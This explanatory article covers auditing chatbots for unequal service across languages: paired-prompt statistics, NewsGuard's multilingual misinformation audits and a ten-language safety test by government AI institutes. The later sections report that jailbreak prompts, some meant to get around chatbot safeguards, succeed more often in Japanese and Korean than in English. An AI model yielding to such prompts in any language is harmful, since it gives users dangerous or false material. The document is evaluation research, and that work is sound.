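# Testing whether chatbots serve speakers of different languages equally

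## What a language equity audit measures, and the statistics it needs

A language equity audit tests whether a chatbot serves people equally well whichever language they write in. The auditor prepares each question in two or more languages, puts every version to the same chatbot and scores all the answers by one standard. The versions of a question are called paired prompts, and the auditor analyses them as a matched set so that a hard question counts as hard in every language. The auditor then compares the chatbot's scores in each of the other languages, called comparison languages, with its scores in the reference language, usually English.

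Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with the aim of holding someone accountable. An ordinary performance test may not have that aim. Under this definition, engineers cannot audit their own product, but a sufficiently separate team in the same company can. The auditor usually identifies a possible harm and the people it may affect, names the standard the system should meet, measures performance, and then takes the results to people who can act on them.

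Regulators, journalists, academics, campaign groups, law firms and consultancies all carry out AI audits. Auditors under contract to the company tend to have better access to the system. Outsiders choose their own questions, but they often struggle to get information and risk retaliation when they publish. A language audit suits outsiders better than most kinds because it requires little more than sending questions and reading replies. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke designed the method in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) around that minimal access so that even individual users could apply it. A language audit also looks for quality-of-service harms, which occur when a system does not work equally well for different people.

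### The languages people write in

More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The count covers adults on individual plans and assigns each person the language of the largest share of their messages, so someone who writes mostly in English and sometimes in Arabic counts as an English user. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT, so the non-English group probably numbers several hundred million.

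Public collections of chatbot conversations have a very different mix of languages. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from one widely used set, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and found that 76.3% were in English, although English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once. An auditor who drew test questions from such a set would learn almost nothing about ChatGPT's third-largest language after English.

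### When a difference is a disparity

A disparity is a difference in answer quality, safety, refusal or access that leaves one language group worse off. Some differences harm neither group. For example, a reply may be longer or more polite in Arabic and still contain the same correct advice.

Even the developer can find it hard to tell the two apart. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) analysed 309,815 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, in 20 languages, adjusting for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, with more humour and more praise for the user's ideas. In English and Russian it leaned towards rigour, and more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Someone grieving might well prefer the warmer style. But the researchers also imagine two people who ask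 for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. Anthropic does not yet know how much of this variation is desirable, or whether Claude serves some language communities less well.

The auditor needs to measure an outcome that affects the user's interests, because measuring warmth more precisely would not show whether the chatbot serves speakers of each language equally well. In the business-plan case, the auditor could plant a serious flaw in the plan and count how often replies in each language point it out.

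### Outcomes and standards of equality

Auditors commonly compare accuracy, completeness, harmful advice and refusals. They should also measure availability, meaning whether the user gets a usable service at all. Each outcome needs its own score because a chatbot can do much worse on one than on another. In *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, 59.7% of answers in Zulu received a low overall score, against 10.3% in English. Only 22.5% of the Zulu answers received a low safety score, and 30.9% were wholly or partly in another language. Refusals were rare. The older model GPT-4o declined 2% of the open-ended questions in Zulu and none in English, while the newer GPT-5.4 declined none in either.

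A test that scores only answers can miss differences in availability, because it leaves out people who never got an answer. Some automated services let a model handle a request only when its confidence passes a fixed threshold. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) compared English with 50 other languages on requests that the model had answered correctly in both. Accuracy on those requests was therefore equal, but the English version passed the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

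The auditor must also decide what counts as equal. At least three standards are in use or have been proposed, and a chatbot can meet one and fail another on the same data.

*Equal average quality* means that every language has the same mean score or the same share of correct answers. It is simple to compute and uses every answer. However, an average combines dull and dangerous answers on one scale, so a language can match English on average and still have more harmful answers.

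*An equal rate of serious errors* deals with that problem by counting only the dangerous answers. The two standards can give different results. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* recorded almost equal shares of fully correct answers in English and Arabic, but more harmful or contradictory answers in Arabic. The drawback is that serious errors are usually rare, so an auditor needs many questions to compare their rates.

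*A minimum standard in every language* applies the same limit to each language instead of comparing languages with each other. For example, it might require that no more than 1% of answers in any language contain dangerous advice. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) give the main argument for it in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. If fairness means only a small gap between groups, a developer can achieve it by making the better-served group worse off, which they call "levelling down". In medicine this harms some patients and helps nobody. They propose minimum rates that every group must reach.

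*HealMed* shows that the more equal of two chatbots can give both groups of users worse answers. On open-ended questions, Google's Gemini-3-Flash averaged 3.93 out of 5 both in languages with plentiful digital text and in those with less, while GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 and 4.35. Setting a minimum score works best alongside a comparison of the gap, because two languages can exceed the minimum by very different amounts. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026), which concerns hidden marks in AI-written text, combines measures in this way by reporting the mean, the worst-served language and the number of languages that score below 80% of the best.

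*Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more lenient definition of fairness, under which a model is fair if each language reaches the performance realistically achievable with the resources available for it. This is a reasonable way to judge a developer's effort, but it is less useful to a patient, because a wrong dose is just as dangerous when it results from a shortage of Zulu text.

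### An early study: health questions in four languages

*Better to Ask in English*, a 2023 study by Jin, Chandra and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, includes many of these choices. It tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and MedAlpaca, a smaller model specialised in medicine, both now long out of date. The team compared English with Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, which it chose as the most spoken languages after English, according to Georgia Tech's *Chatbots Are Poor Multilingual Healthcare Consultants, Study Finds*. The two lead authors had also noticed that chatbots did worse in their own native languages.

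The team took 2,070 health questions with expert answers from three English collections and translated them by machine. GPT-3.5 answered each question in each language. It then served as the model judge, that is, a language model that scores a model's answers, in this case its own. The judge compared every answer with the expert's and chose one of four labels. Adding up the three collections gives these totals:

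| Judge's label for GPT-3.5's answer | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More comprehensive and appropriate than the expert's | 1,857 (89.7%) | 1,651 (79.8%) | 1,599 (77.2%) | 1,124 (54.3%) |
| Less comprehensive and appropriate | 119 (5.7%) | 237 (11.4%) | 242 (11.7%) | 586 (28.3%) |
| Neither contradictory nor similar | 83 (4.0%) | 153 (7.4%) | 163 (7.9%) | 249 (12.0%) |
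| Contradicts the expert's | 11 (0.5%) | 29 (1.4%) | 66 (3.2%) | 111 (5.4%) |

Scientific American's *Chatbots Struggle to Answer Medical Questions in Widely Spoken Languages* reported that about 10% of the English answers were unacceptable, against 20% in Spanish, 23% in Chinese and 45% in Hindi. Those percentages count every answer below the table's first row, including answers whose only fault was being less detailed than an expert's. Counting only contradictions, the Hindi figure was 5.4%, about ten times the English rate. Hindi speakers fared much worse on both measures, but a health ministry would make rather different decisions based on a 45% failure rate than on a 5.4% one.

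The scoring is the weakest part of the study. Medical experts checked 103 answers per language, and the judge's label matched their majority view about 94% of the time in English and 95% in Spanish, but only 84% in Hindi and 78% in Chinese. Only one expert checked each Hindi batch, and two checked each Chinese batch. The experts saw the judge's label and reasoning before giving their own opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree. Chandra acknowledged to Scientific American that translation errors could explain some of the mistakes in Chinese and Hindi.

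Newer work has better translations and much better models. Two bilingual medical experts reviewed every translated question in *HealMed*, which compares average accuracy in six languages with plentiful digital text and three with less (Thai, Swahili and Zulu). The gap was between 1.9 and 5.5 percentage points for the five proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, and reached 26.8 points for one open model. Averaged across all 14 models, accuracy was lower than in English by 6.5 points in Chinese, 15.4 in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. The test leaves out Hindi, so it cannot show whether the largest gap from 2023 has closed.

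The choice of reference language also affects the result. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models in 12 languages. On questions first written in English, the models scored significantly lower in most languages than in English. On questions first written in Spanish, with Spanish as the reference, the gaps among the well-resourced languages were notably smaller. A plausible explanation is that English has an advantage when it is the original and the other versions are translations. Scores in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu lagged under both references, so the direction of translation is less likely to explain those gaps.

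### The statistical terms in one small example

Suppose an auditor asks two chatbots the same 100 health questions, once in English and once in Arabic, and counts the correct answers. The numbers are invented.

| | English | Arabic | Arabic minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 90 | 80 | −10 |
| Chatbot B | 82 | 84 | +2 |
| Average | 86 | 82 | −4 |

A factor is something the auditor varies, and its levels are the values it takes. Here the factors are language (English, Arabic) and chatbot (A, B). Each combination of levels, such as Arabic questions put to chatbot A, is a cell, so the table has four cells. A study that tests such combinations has a factorial design.

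A simple effect is the effect of one factor at a single level of the other. The simple effect of language is 80 − 90 = −10 points for chatbot A and 84 − 82 = +2 points for chatbot B. The main effect of language is the average of these simple effects, (−10 + 2) / 2 = −4 points. The interaction is the difference between them, −10 − 2 = −12 points. If both chatbots had the same gap, the interaction would be zero and the main effect would describe each chatbot correctly. Here, the main effect understates the gap for Arabic speakers who use A and wrongly implies a disadvantage for those who use B, which scores 2 points higher in Arabic.

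All these figures come from only 100 questions, and another 100 would give somewhat different ones. To judge whether A's gap could be luck, the auditor uses the paired prompts. Suppose A got 76 questions right in both languages and 6 wrong in both. Those 82 pairs favour neither language. Of the remaining 18, A answered 14 correctly only in English and 4 correctly only in Arabic. If language made no difference, each of the 18 would be like the toss of a fair coin, and 18 tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction, about 3% of the time. That 3% is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the chatbot treats the two languages alike.

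A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives a range for the size of the gap. For chatbot A, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −18 to −2 points. The method produces ranges that contain the true gap in about 95 of every 100 audits. The whole interval is below zero, which agrees with the low p-value, but the gap could be trivial or very serious. Suppose chatbot B answered 7 questions correctly only in English and 9 only in Arabic. The p-value is then 0.80, and the interval runs from about −6 to +10 points. This is not evidence of equal service, since accuracy in Arabic could still be 6 points lower.

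By the same arithmetic, the main effect's interval runs from about −10 to +2 if the two chatbots' language gaps fall on unrelated questions. Because that interval includes zero, an auditor who reported only the main effect would report no significant language gap, even though chatbot A has one.

With more than two languages, auditors often begin with an overall (omnibus) test of whether there is any difference among the groups being compared. To find out which languages differ, they need contrasts, which are specific comparisons such as Hindi against English, ideally chosen before anyone sees the data. Jin and colleagues worked in this order when they studied consistency, meaning how similar a model's answers are when it gets the same question ten times. Their overall tests were all significant, and they then compared every pair of languages with a method that adjusts for the number of comparisons,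 since running many tests will produce some "significant" results by chance.

With the model's randomness setting at zero, Hindi scored 0.167 below English on one measure of similarity in meaning for one of the question collections (interval −0.189 to −0.144). Spanish scored only 0.006 below English (interval −0.029 to 0.016, p = 0.90). At a higher randomness setting, the Spanish gap was 0.021 and clearly significant. The two Spanish results are compatible because they come from different conditions, but the first test could not have excluded a gap of 0.021, which lies inside its interval.

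Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists. In the invented audit, a true gap of 5 points would reach significance only about one time in five. With 400 questions, the chance would be about two in three. An auditor who finds no significant gap should therefore report the smallest gap the test had a good chance of detecting.

Large tests can detect gaps too small to matter. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) estimated how much comprehension five recent models lose across 16 languages, beyond the loss each model shows between English and Portuguese. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the extra loss was 0.012, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.016. The interval excludes zero, so there is almost certainly some extra loss, but this doesn't show whether users would notice it.

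To claim that two groups receive equal service, an auditor has to set an equivalence margin in advance, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and then show that the whole confidence interval fits inside it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses this method for patients' race and sex instead of language, and finds that ratings of pain severity were equivalent to within one point across 24 model configurations and 50 clinical cases. Its protocol also calls for auditors to publish the smallest effect they could have detected, so readers can tell whether a finding of no gap is well supported or the test was too small to find one.

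## False news claims in seven languages: how the choice of languages decides the result

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites and catalogues false claims, tested ten chatbots in seven languages for the January 2025 edition of its regular audit. The results can make English users look better served than others, worse served or about equally served, depending on which languages an auditor compares with English.

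### Ten chatbots and 300 responses per language

NewsGuard's *AI's Multilingual Failure*, a press release dated 7 February 2025, lists the chatbots, which included ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Claude, Copilot and Meta AI. The languages were English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish. NewsGuard sells its data to AI companies as a way to reduce misinformation, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

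According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts pick ten false claims circulating online and write three prompts about each. One asks neutrally about the claim, one assumes it is true and asks for more details, and one imitates someone who wants to spread it, sometimes with instructions meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Each chatbot therefore receives 30 prompts per language, and ten chatbots give 300 responses. The published rates fit that total exactly. For example, the Chinese failure rate of 51.33% is 154 out of 300.

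Analysts mark each response as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A response that repeats the claim with only a word of caution counts as misinformation. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) counts both misinformation and non-responses as failures, although being misled is usually worse than getting no answer. In NewsGuard's *October 2024 -- French-Language AI Misinformation Monitor* (2024), chatbots failed 25.33% of the time but repeated falsehoods only 13.33% of the time, so nearly half of the failures were non-responses. The share of Russian answers that contained a falsehood may therefore be lower than the 55% failure rate.

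NewsGuard did not say in the press release whether it tested the same ten claims in all seven languages. If the claims differed, some of the differences between languages may come from the claims.

### Testing English against one language, or against six

Each p-value in the table comes from the same calculation, shown here for Russian and English. Together, the two languages had 294 failures in 600 responses, or 49%. If language made no difference, the gap between two samples of 300 would have a standard error, or typical size by chance, of √(0.49 × 0.51 × (1/300 + 1/300)) = 0.041, or 4.1 percentage points. The observed gap of 12 points is 2.9 times as large, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. A positive gap means more failures than in English.

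| Language | Failures | Failure rate | Gap from English in points (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 165 of 300 | 55.0% | +12.0 (4.1 to 19.9) | 0.003 |
| Chinese | 154 of 300 | 51.3% | +8.3 (0.4 to 16.3) | 0.04 |
| Spanish | 144 of 300 | 48.0% | +5.0 (−3.0 to 13.0) | 0.22 |
| German | 130 of 300 | 43.3% | +0.3 (−7.6 to 8.3) | 0.93 |
| English | 129 of 300 | 43.0% | | |
| Italian | 116 of 300 | 38.7% | −4.3 (−12.2 to 3.5) | 0.28 |
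| French | 103 of 300 | 34.3% | −8.7 (−16.4 to −0.9) | 0.03 |
| All six except English | 812 of 1,800 | 45.1% | +2.1 (−3.9 to 8.2) | 0.50 |

If every language had the same failure rate, each would have about 134 failures, but the actual counts run from 103 to 165. A chi-squared test, the usual test for such counts, gives a statistic of 37.5, and chance would produce one that large roughly once in 700,000 audits. An auditor who reported only the last row would miss this variation, because that row shows no significant difference between English and the other languages.

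The two results are compatible because pooling combines Russian and Chinese, where the chatbots failed more often than in English, with Italian and French, where they failed less often. These differences mostly cancel out, even though the best and worst languages are more than 20 points apart. Three of the six separate comparisons have p-values below 5%, but only the Russian one would remain significant after the usual correction for making six comparisons.

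These simple tests treat all 300 responses in a language as independent, but each of the ten false claims accounts for 30 of them, and many chatbots may fail on the same claim if Russian websites have repeated it heavily. If the claims differed between languages and responses about the same claim had a correlation of 0.1, the 300 responses would contain about as much information as 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) = 77 independent ones, and the p-value for Russian against English would rise from 0.003 to about 0.14. If all the languages received the same claims, less information would probably be lost, because a claim that is difficult in every language affects both sides of the comparison. In either case, ten claims are a small sample of the false news in circulation.

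### How the selection changes the answer

An auditor who could compare English with only two of NewsGuard's six other languages would have 15 possible pairs to choose from. Ten of these pairs have a higher average failure rate than English, and five have a lower one. Russian and Chinese average 53.2%, about 10 points worse than English, while Italian and French average 36.5%, 6.5 points better. An auditor could pick either pair for sensible reasons, so two careful audits could reach opposite conclusions about whether chatbots fail more often in English.

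The result also depends on how the languages are weighted. The pooled figure counts Italian as heavily as Chinese, which has far more speakers. *Whose Facts Count?* gives estimated shares of the world's internet users for four of the six languages: 19.4% for Chinese, 7.9% for Spanish, 3.4% for German and 3.0% for French. The average failure rate for those four is about 44% with equal weights, one point above English, and about 48% when weighted by internet users, five points above English. The weighted figure is closer to what a typical user of these languages would experience, but Chinese dominates it, so it barely reflects the results for German or French.

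The choice of reference language can change the result even more. With French as the reference, the other six languages together are 12 points worse, and every one of them is worse than French. Choosing French for that reason after seeing the data would be misleading, because the best of seven scores is probably due in part to luck. Auditors should choose the reference in advance and explain why. English is a natural choice for an American public service because most users write in it, but a Swiss service might use German. To measure how far each language falls short of the best available service, auditors can compare every language with the best one, provided they announce that rule beforehand and allow for luck in the best score.

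Other recent tests also show that averaging languages together can hide a large gap. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in each of the others. Without Hindi, the researchers would have found almost equal accuracy across languages. If they had averaged Hindi with the other four non-English languages, the gap with English would have shrunk from at least ten points to about two.

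The questions in that study came from different articles in each language, so some of the Hindi gap could be due to harder questions. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) avoids this problem by giving eight models the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. It scores each model on how well it separates true claims from false ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, the models scored only 0.046 higher in English than in the other languages, but one model fell from 0.857 in English to 0.523 in Arabic, barely better than guessing.

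### Later rounds

Rates from one month's claims may not hold for the next. The French failure rate rose from 25.3% in October 2024 to 34.3% in the seven-language audit, a change about as large as the gap between French and English. Chatbots also don't always do better in French than in English. *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) tested one chatbot on false claims about the war in Iran and found that it repeated them 50% of the time in English and 56.6% in French. If NewsGuard used its standard 30 prompts, the difference is two responses.

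NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that repeating an audit weeks later will probably give different results, because reliable reporting on false claims appears over time and companies update their chatbots. This is a good reason to test all the languages at the same time. It also makes a ranking from January 2025 weak evidence of how the languages rank now.

A newer round, reported in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China false claims in just two languages, English and Mandarin. On the neutral and leading prompts (220 responses per language), the chatbots repeated falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. The simple test gives a p-value of about 0.04. However, the article's separate figures for claims about Taiwan and claims about the West imply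 a Mandarin rate nearer 32%, which would raise the p-value above 0.05.

Three of the chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi) did worse in English. Lin and Blachez describe Meta's gap as the largest because its rate in Mandarin was 2.5 times its rate in English (25% against 10%). With 20 responses per language, those rates amount to five falsehoods and two. DeepSeek's rates, 50% and 30%, differ by 20 percentage points, compared with 15 for Meta, so DeepSeek has the largest gap if the rates are subtracted rather than divided.

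NewsGuard attributes the language gap to chatbots relying on whatever content is most available in a language, much of which state media supply in Russian and Chinese. The 2026 round offers some support for this, since Mandarin responses cited the Chinese sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times, while English responses never cited Sputnik. But the explanation does not show why the chatbots failed less often in French than in English in 2025. It also depends on which falsehoods are tested. Claims that spread mainly on English-language websites might cause more failures in English than in Russian or Chinese, so an auditor should choose claims as carefully as languages.

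An audit in English alone cannot detect differences between languages. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with NewsGuard, found that six popular chatbots debunked Russian, Chinese and Iranian false narratives about three-quarters of the time. All the questions were in English, and NPR cautions that the user's language may affect the results.

### Grounds for choosing languages

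*The population served* is the best starting point for an audit of a particular service. According to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), about 71 million people in the United States speak a language other than English at home, but only about 27 million of them speak English less than "very well". The second number is more relevant because a bilingual user can switch to English when the chatbot does badly in Spanish. An audit that covers this group's main languages can support a conclusion about most of the people who depend on the service in their own language, but not about speakers of the languages left out, who may be the worst served.

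High stakes can justify including a language with few speakers. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights recommends that decisions about language assistance consider the number or proportion of people who need it, how often they use the service, how important the service is to them, and the resources and costs involved. An auditor could consider the same four factors when choosing languages. For example, a hospital might test its chatbot in a language that only a few hundred patients speak if the chatbot explains how to take medicines after surgery. The result would apply to that hospital and that task.

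*The amount of training text* matters when the auditor wants to know why gaps arise. Models generally learn less about languages with little digital text. To test whether service gets worse as text gets scarcer, the auditor needs several languages at each level of scarcity. An auditor who compared only English and Zulu would find a gap but could not attribute it to a shortage of text, because the languages differ in many other ways.

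*Script and language family* raise the same difficulty. In NewsGuard's audit, the two languages with the highest failure rates were the only two that do not use the Latin alphabet, but both also have extensive state media, so the data cannot show which factor explains the failures. Adding Japanese, which has a different script and a free press, and Vietnamese, which has a Latin script and a state-controlled press, would help. In Suzgun and colleagues' results, Russian and Arabic scored about as well as English, so a different script is not enough by itself to lower accuracy, at least on that task. One language also cannot represent its whole family. Spanish, Italian and French are closely related, yet their failure rates in NewsGuard's audit ranged from 48% to 34%.

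A *language variety* is a regional or social form of a language. "Spanish" could mean the Spanish of Madrid or of Mexico City, and "Chinese" could mean text in mainland China's simplified characters or Taiwan's traditional ones. The choice could affect which websites a chatbot finds, particularly for questions about Taiwanese politics. An auditor should either name the variety tested and limit the conclusion to it, or test several.

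Someone who knows the language well has to check the prompts and the scoring, and native speakers, who are best able to do this, may be hard to find for smaller languages. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reports the same problem with interpreters. Dropping every language without a reviewer would tend to remove the languages in which chatbots are weakest. If the auditor cannot find a reviewer for a language, the report should list that language as untested, so that readers do not mistake its absence for a good result.

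These reasons for choosing languages often conflict. An auditor working for a city government would probably choose the languages its residents most need, while a researcher studying causes would want languages that differ in planned ways, even if few local people speak them. A larger set, such as the ten languages used in a joint test by government AI institutes, can serve both purposes. But on the same budget, adding languages leaves fewer prompts for each, which makes each comparison less precise.

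### Why no selection stands for "non-English"

An audit's results describe only the languages the auditor chose, however good the choice. NewsGuard's 1,800 responses in six languages other than English give a fairly precise average for those six. The narrow interval around that average accounts for uncertainty about the responses, but not for the much larger uncertainty that comes from the choice of languages.

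A rough calculation shows how large that second uncertainty is. Suppose, generously, that the six languages were a random draw from all the languages people use with chatbots, and that failure rates followed a bell curve. The six rates average 45%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 7.8 points, so the 95% range for the rate in one further language would run from about 23% to 67%. The audit would give almost no information about whether a speaker of Hindi or Swahili was better or worse off than an English speaker. Even that range may be too optimistic for a language with little digital text, because the six are not a random draw. Five are European, and all six have plenty of digital text.

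*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) rightly limits its conclusions to the languages and models it tested. It tests seven American and Chinese models in English and Chinese to see which country's institutions they assume when a user does not name a country, and it proposes Spanish, French, Arabic and Hindi as the next languages to test. An auditor with results in Russian and Chinese should likewise name those two languages in the headline.

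### Counting whether a service exists

Before comparing answers, the auditor should check that speakers of each language can get one. According to the Rutgers School of Communication and Information's *Online Barriers to Food Assistance*, Salas, Rivera and Singh reviewed 56 websites for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food. The sites covered the states and six territories. The researchers chose Spanish because it is the most widely spoken language in the United States after English. Only 11 sites had a chatbot, and only 4 of those chatbots offered Spanish.

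An English speaker could use a chatbot on 20% of the sites and a Spanish speaker on 7%. Comparing only the chatbots' answers would have left out the seven English-only chatbots and might have found no disparity. Because the researchers set out to review every state's site, the difference in access needs no significance test. The 45 sites with no chatbot in either language don't contribute to the gap, but they show that most applicants in both groups had to get help another way.

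New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Insights from an Audit of SNAP Websites' Chatbot Services* (2024) lists Florida, Kansas, Kentucky and Massachusetts as the four states with Spanish chatbots. New Mexico, where many people speak Spanish, had a chatbot only in English. Weighting each state by its number of Spanish-speaking applicants would be more informative than counting websites, because Florida has many more such applicants than Kansas.

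Offering Spanish did not guarantee a usable service. Some of the chatbots gave equitable responses in both languages, but others could not distinguish a question about "when" from one about "how", or sent Spanish speakers to pages in English. One could not interpret the word "SNAP" in Spanish. An auditor should record these cases as available but failing, separately from sites with no Spanish option, because repairing a Spanish service is a different task from adding one. The Rutgers team has since built and tested a bilingual prototype for New Jersey. The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Advancing Language Equity in Chatbot Design for New Jersey’s Public Services* (2026) reports that the state's own SNAP website still had no chatbot for residents in August 2026.

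### Why existing users are a poor guide

An auditor might instead pick languages by looking at who already uses a chatbot, but this could underrepresent languages that many internet users speak. *Whose Facts Count?* uses 600 conversations from a collection linked to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. If the languages had appeared in proportion to their shares of internet users, the sample would have contained about 31 conversations in Arabic, 29 in Hindi and 26 in Indonesian, instead of one of each. Chinese made up 1.8% of the conversations, while its speakers made up 19.4% of internet users.

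The Arabic shortfall is far too large to be sampling chance. *Whose Facts Count?* reports that if the collection matched the internet population, the probability of it containing one or fewer Arabic conversations would be less than one in a trillion. Internet users are an imperfect benchmark, though, since many of them do not use chatbots.

A bigger sample would supply more Arabic conversations but wouldn't solve the whole problem. People who find that a chatbot works badly in their language may give up and vanish from the records, or switch to English and be counted as English users. Worse service in a language would therefore make testing it look less necessary. An auditor can avoid this by choosing languages from a census, school enrolment figures or a public agency's interpreter requests, and by setting the number of questions in each language beforehand. Interviews with people who stopped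 using the chatbot could supply questions that the records lack.

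## A ten-language test by government AI institutes: translation and scoring

Around the start of 2025, AI institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union tested whether the safeguards of two language models worked equally well in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests, and the other countries were Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The participants belong to a network that also includes the United States, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

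The full results appeared in January 2026. According to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the exercise aimed mainly to build a better shared way of testing models across languages. Its records are useful to other auditors because they describe in detail how translation and scoring went wrong.

### How the exercise worked

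*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes wanted some languages with plentiful digital text and some with little, and they needed fluent speakers on their own staff. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), which are both open-weight (anyone can download them). The results are labelled only Model A and Model B. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current chatbots.

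The English test set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaking prompts, meant to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Another 148 were about privacy, and 100 each were about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless. The institutes used people and machines to translate more than 6,000 prompts, and native speakers checked the translations.

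Some languages received only part of the prompt set. The Canadian team translated 148 prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi, and left out the main jailbreaking set, where safeguards proved weakest. A simple average would therefore overstate how well safeguards work in Cantonese and Farsi compared with Japanese or Korean. The overall figures may exclude such languages for this reason.

The published results use a single run per language. Repeat runs in English, Japanese and Mandarin gave similar results, but the other seven languages were run only once. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators then reviewed the model's labels and overrode any they disagreed with.

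### A small average gap, and a reversal on privacy

On average, people found 85.1% of Model A's responses acceptable and 73.7% of Model B's. The acceptance rate was above 80% in every language for Model A and above 60% for Model B. Rates in other languages were generally slightly lower than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points. They were lower in Mandarin and Japanese as well as in languages with less digital text, such as Kiswahili.

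Some of the largest gaps between languages were in jailbreaking. The Japanese team found that jailbreak attempts against one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, while the rates for the other model were 33% and 23%. The Korean team compared responses to the same prompt in both languages and found 127 cases in which a real difference in content changed the outcome. The attempt worked only in Korean in 98 of these cases and only in English in 29. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 10,000 audits, even if the two models always failed on the same prompts.

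English did worse on privacy. Its acceptability rate was about 8 percentage points below that of the best other language for Model A and about 14 points below for Model B, or roughly 12 and 21 responses out of 148. Comparing English with the best of the other languages exaggerates the difference, because the top score is probably partly luck. The French team's comparison avoids this problem, and both models still did 6 to 8 points better in French than in English on one set of privacy prompts. But that set had only 36 prompts, so the difference is two or three responses.

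Part of the privacy reversal may come from the scoring. The English annotators overruled the judge most often on privacy, typically because a response began with a warning and then helped anyway. If annotators in other languages were more forgiving of such responses, English would look worse even if the models behaved the same way in every language. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in content, which suggests that scoring is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. They do not give a separate figure for privacy.

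Across all tasks combined, French and English scores differed by only about 1%, but both models did better in French on those privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points better in English on jailbreaking.

### How translation changes the question

A paired comparison depends on both versions of a prompt having the same meaning, which even careful human translation can fail to preserve. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined a widely used set of translated maths problems and found one in which "every second glass" costs 60% of the full price in English, but each additional glass does in German. If a glass costs $5 and the customer buys 16, the English wording gives $64 and the German gives $50. A model that solved the German problem correctly would be marked wrong, and the test would show a language gap caused entirely by the translation.

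The researchers retranslated a question whenever most of the strong models failed it. This removes many translation errors that make models look worse in a language than they are, but it leaves errors that make a question easier, because models pass those questions. An auditor should also check a random sample of the questions that models answered correctly.

The translation of one verb can change whether a safety-test prompt looks harmful. In the joint exercise, an English prompt asked about forging handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy". The Malay request was more innocent, so a helpful answer to it is weak evidence that safeguards are worse in Malay.

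Names caused problems whether translators left them in English or spelled them in the local script. Translators were supposed to leave proper names untranslated. In Farsi, which is written from right to left, this put English words running the other way in the middle of sentences, and the Canadian team could not tell how much the mixture affected the answers. Some Telugu and Cantonese prompts used the local script instead, and the models often failed to recognise the people named. One model garbled a Japanese student's name and school in Telugu, then declined to give private information about the person it had misidentified. That response is acceptable under the scoring rules, but it shows little about whether the safeguard works.

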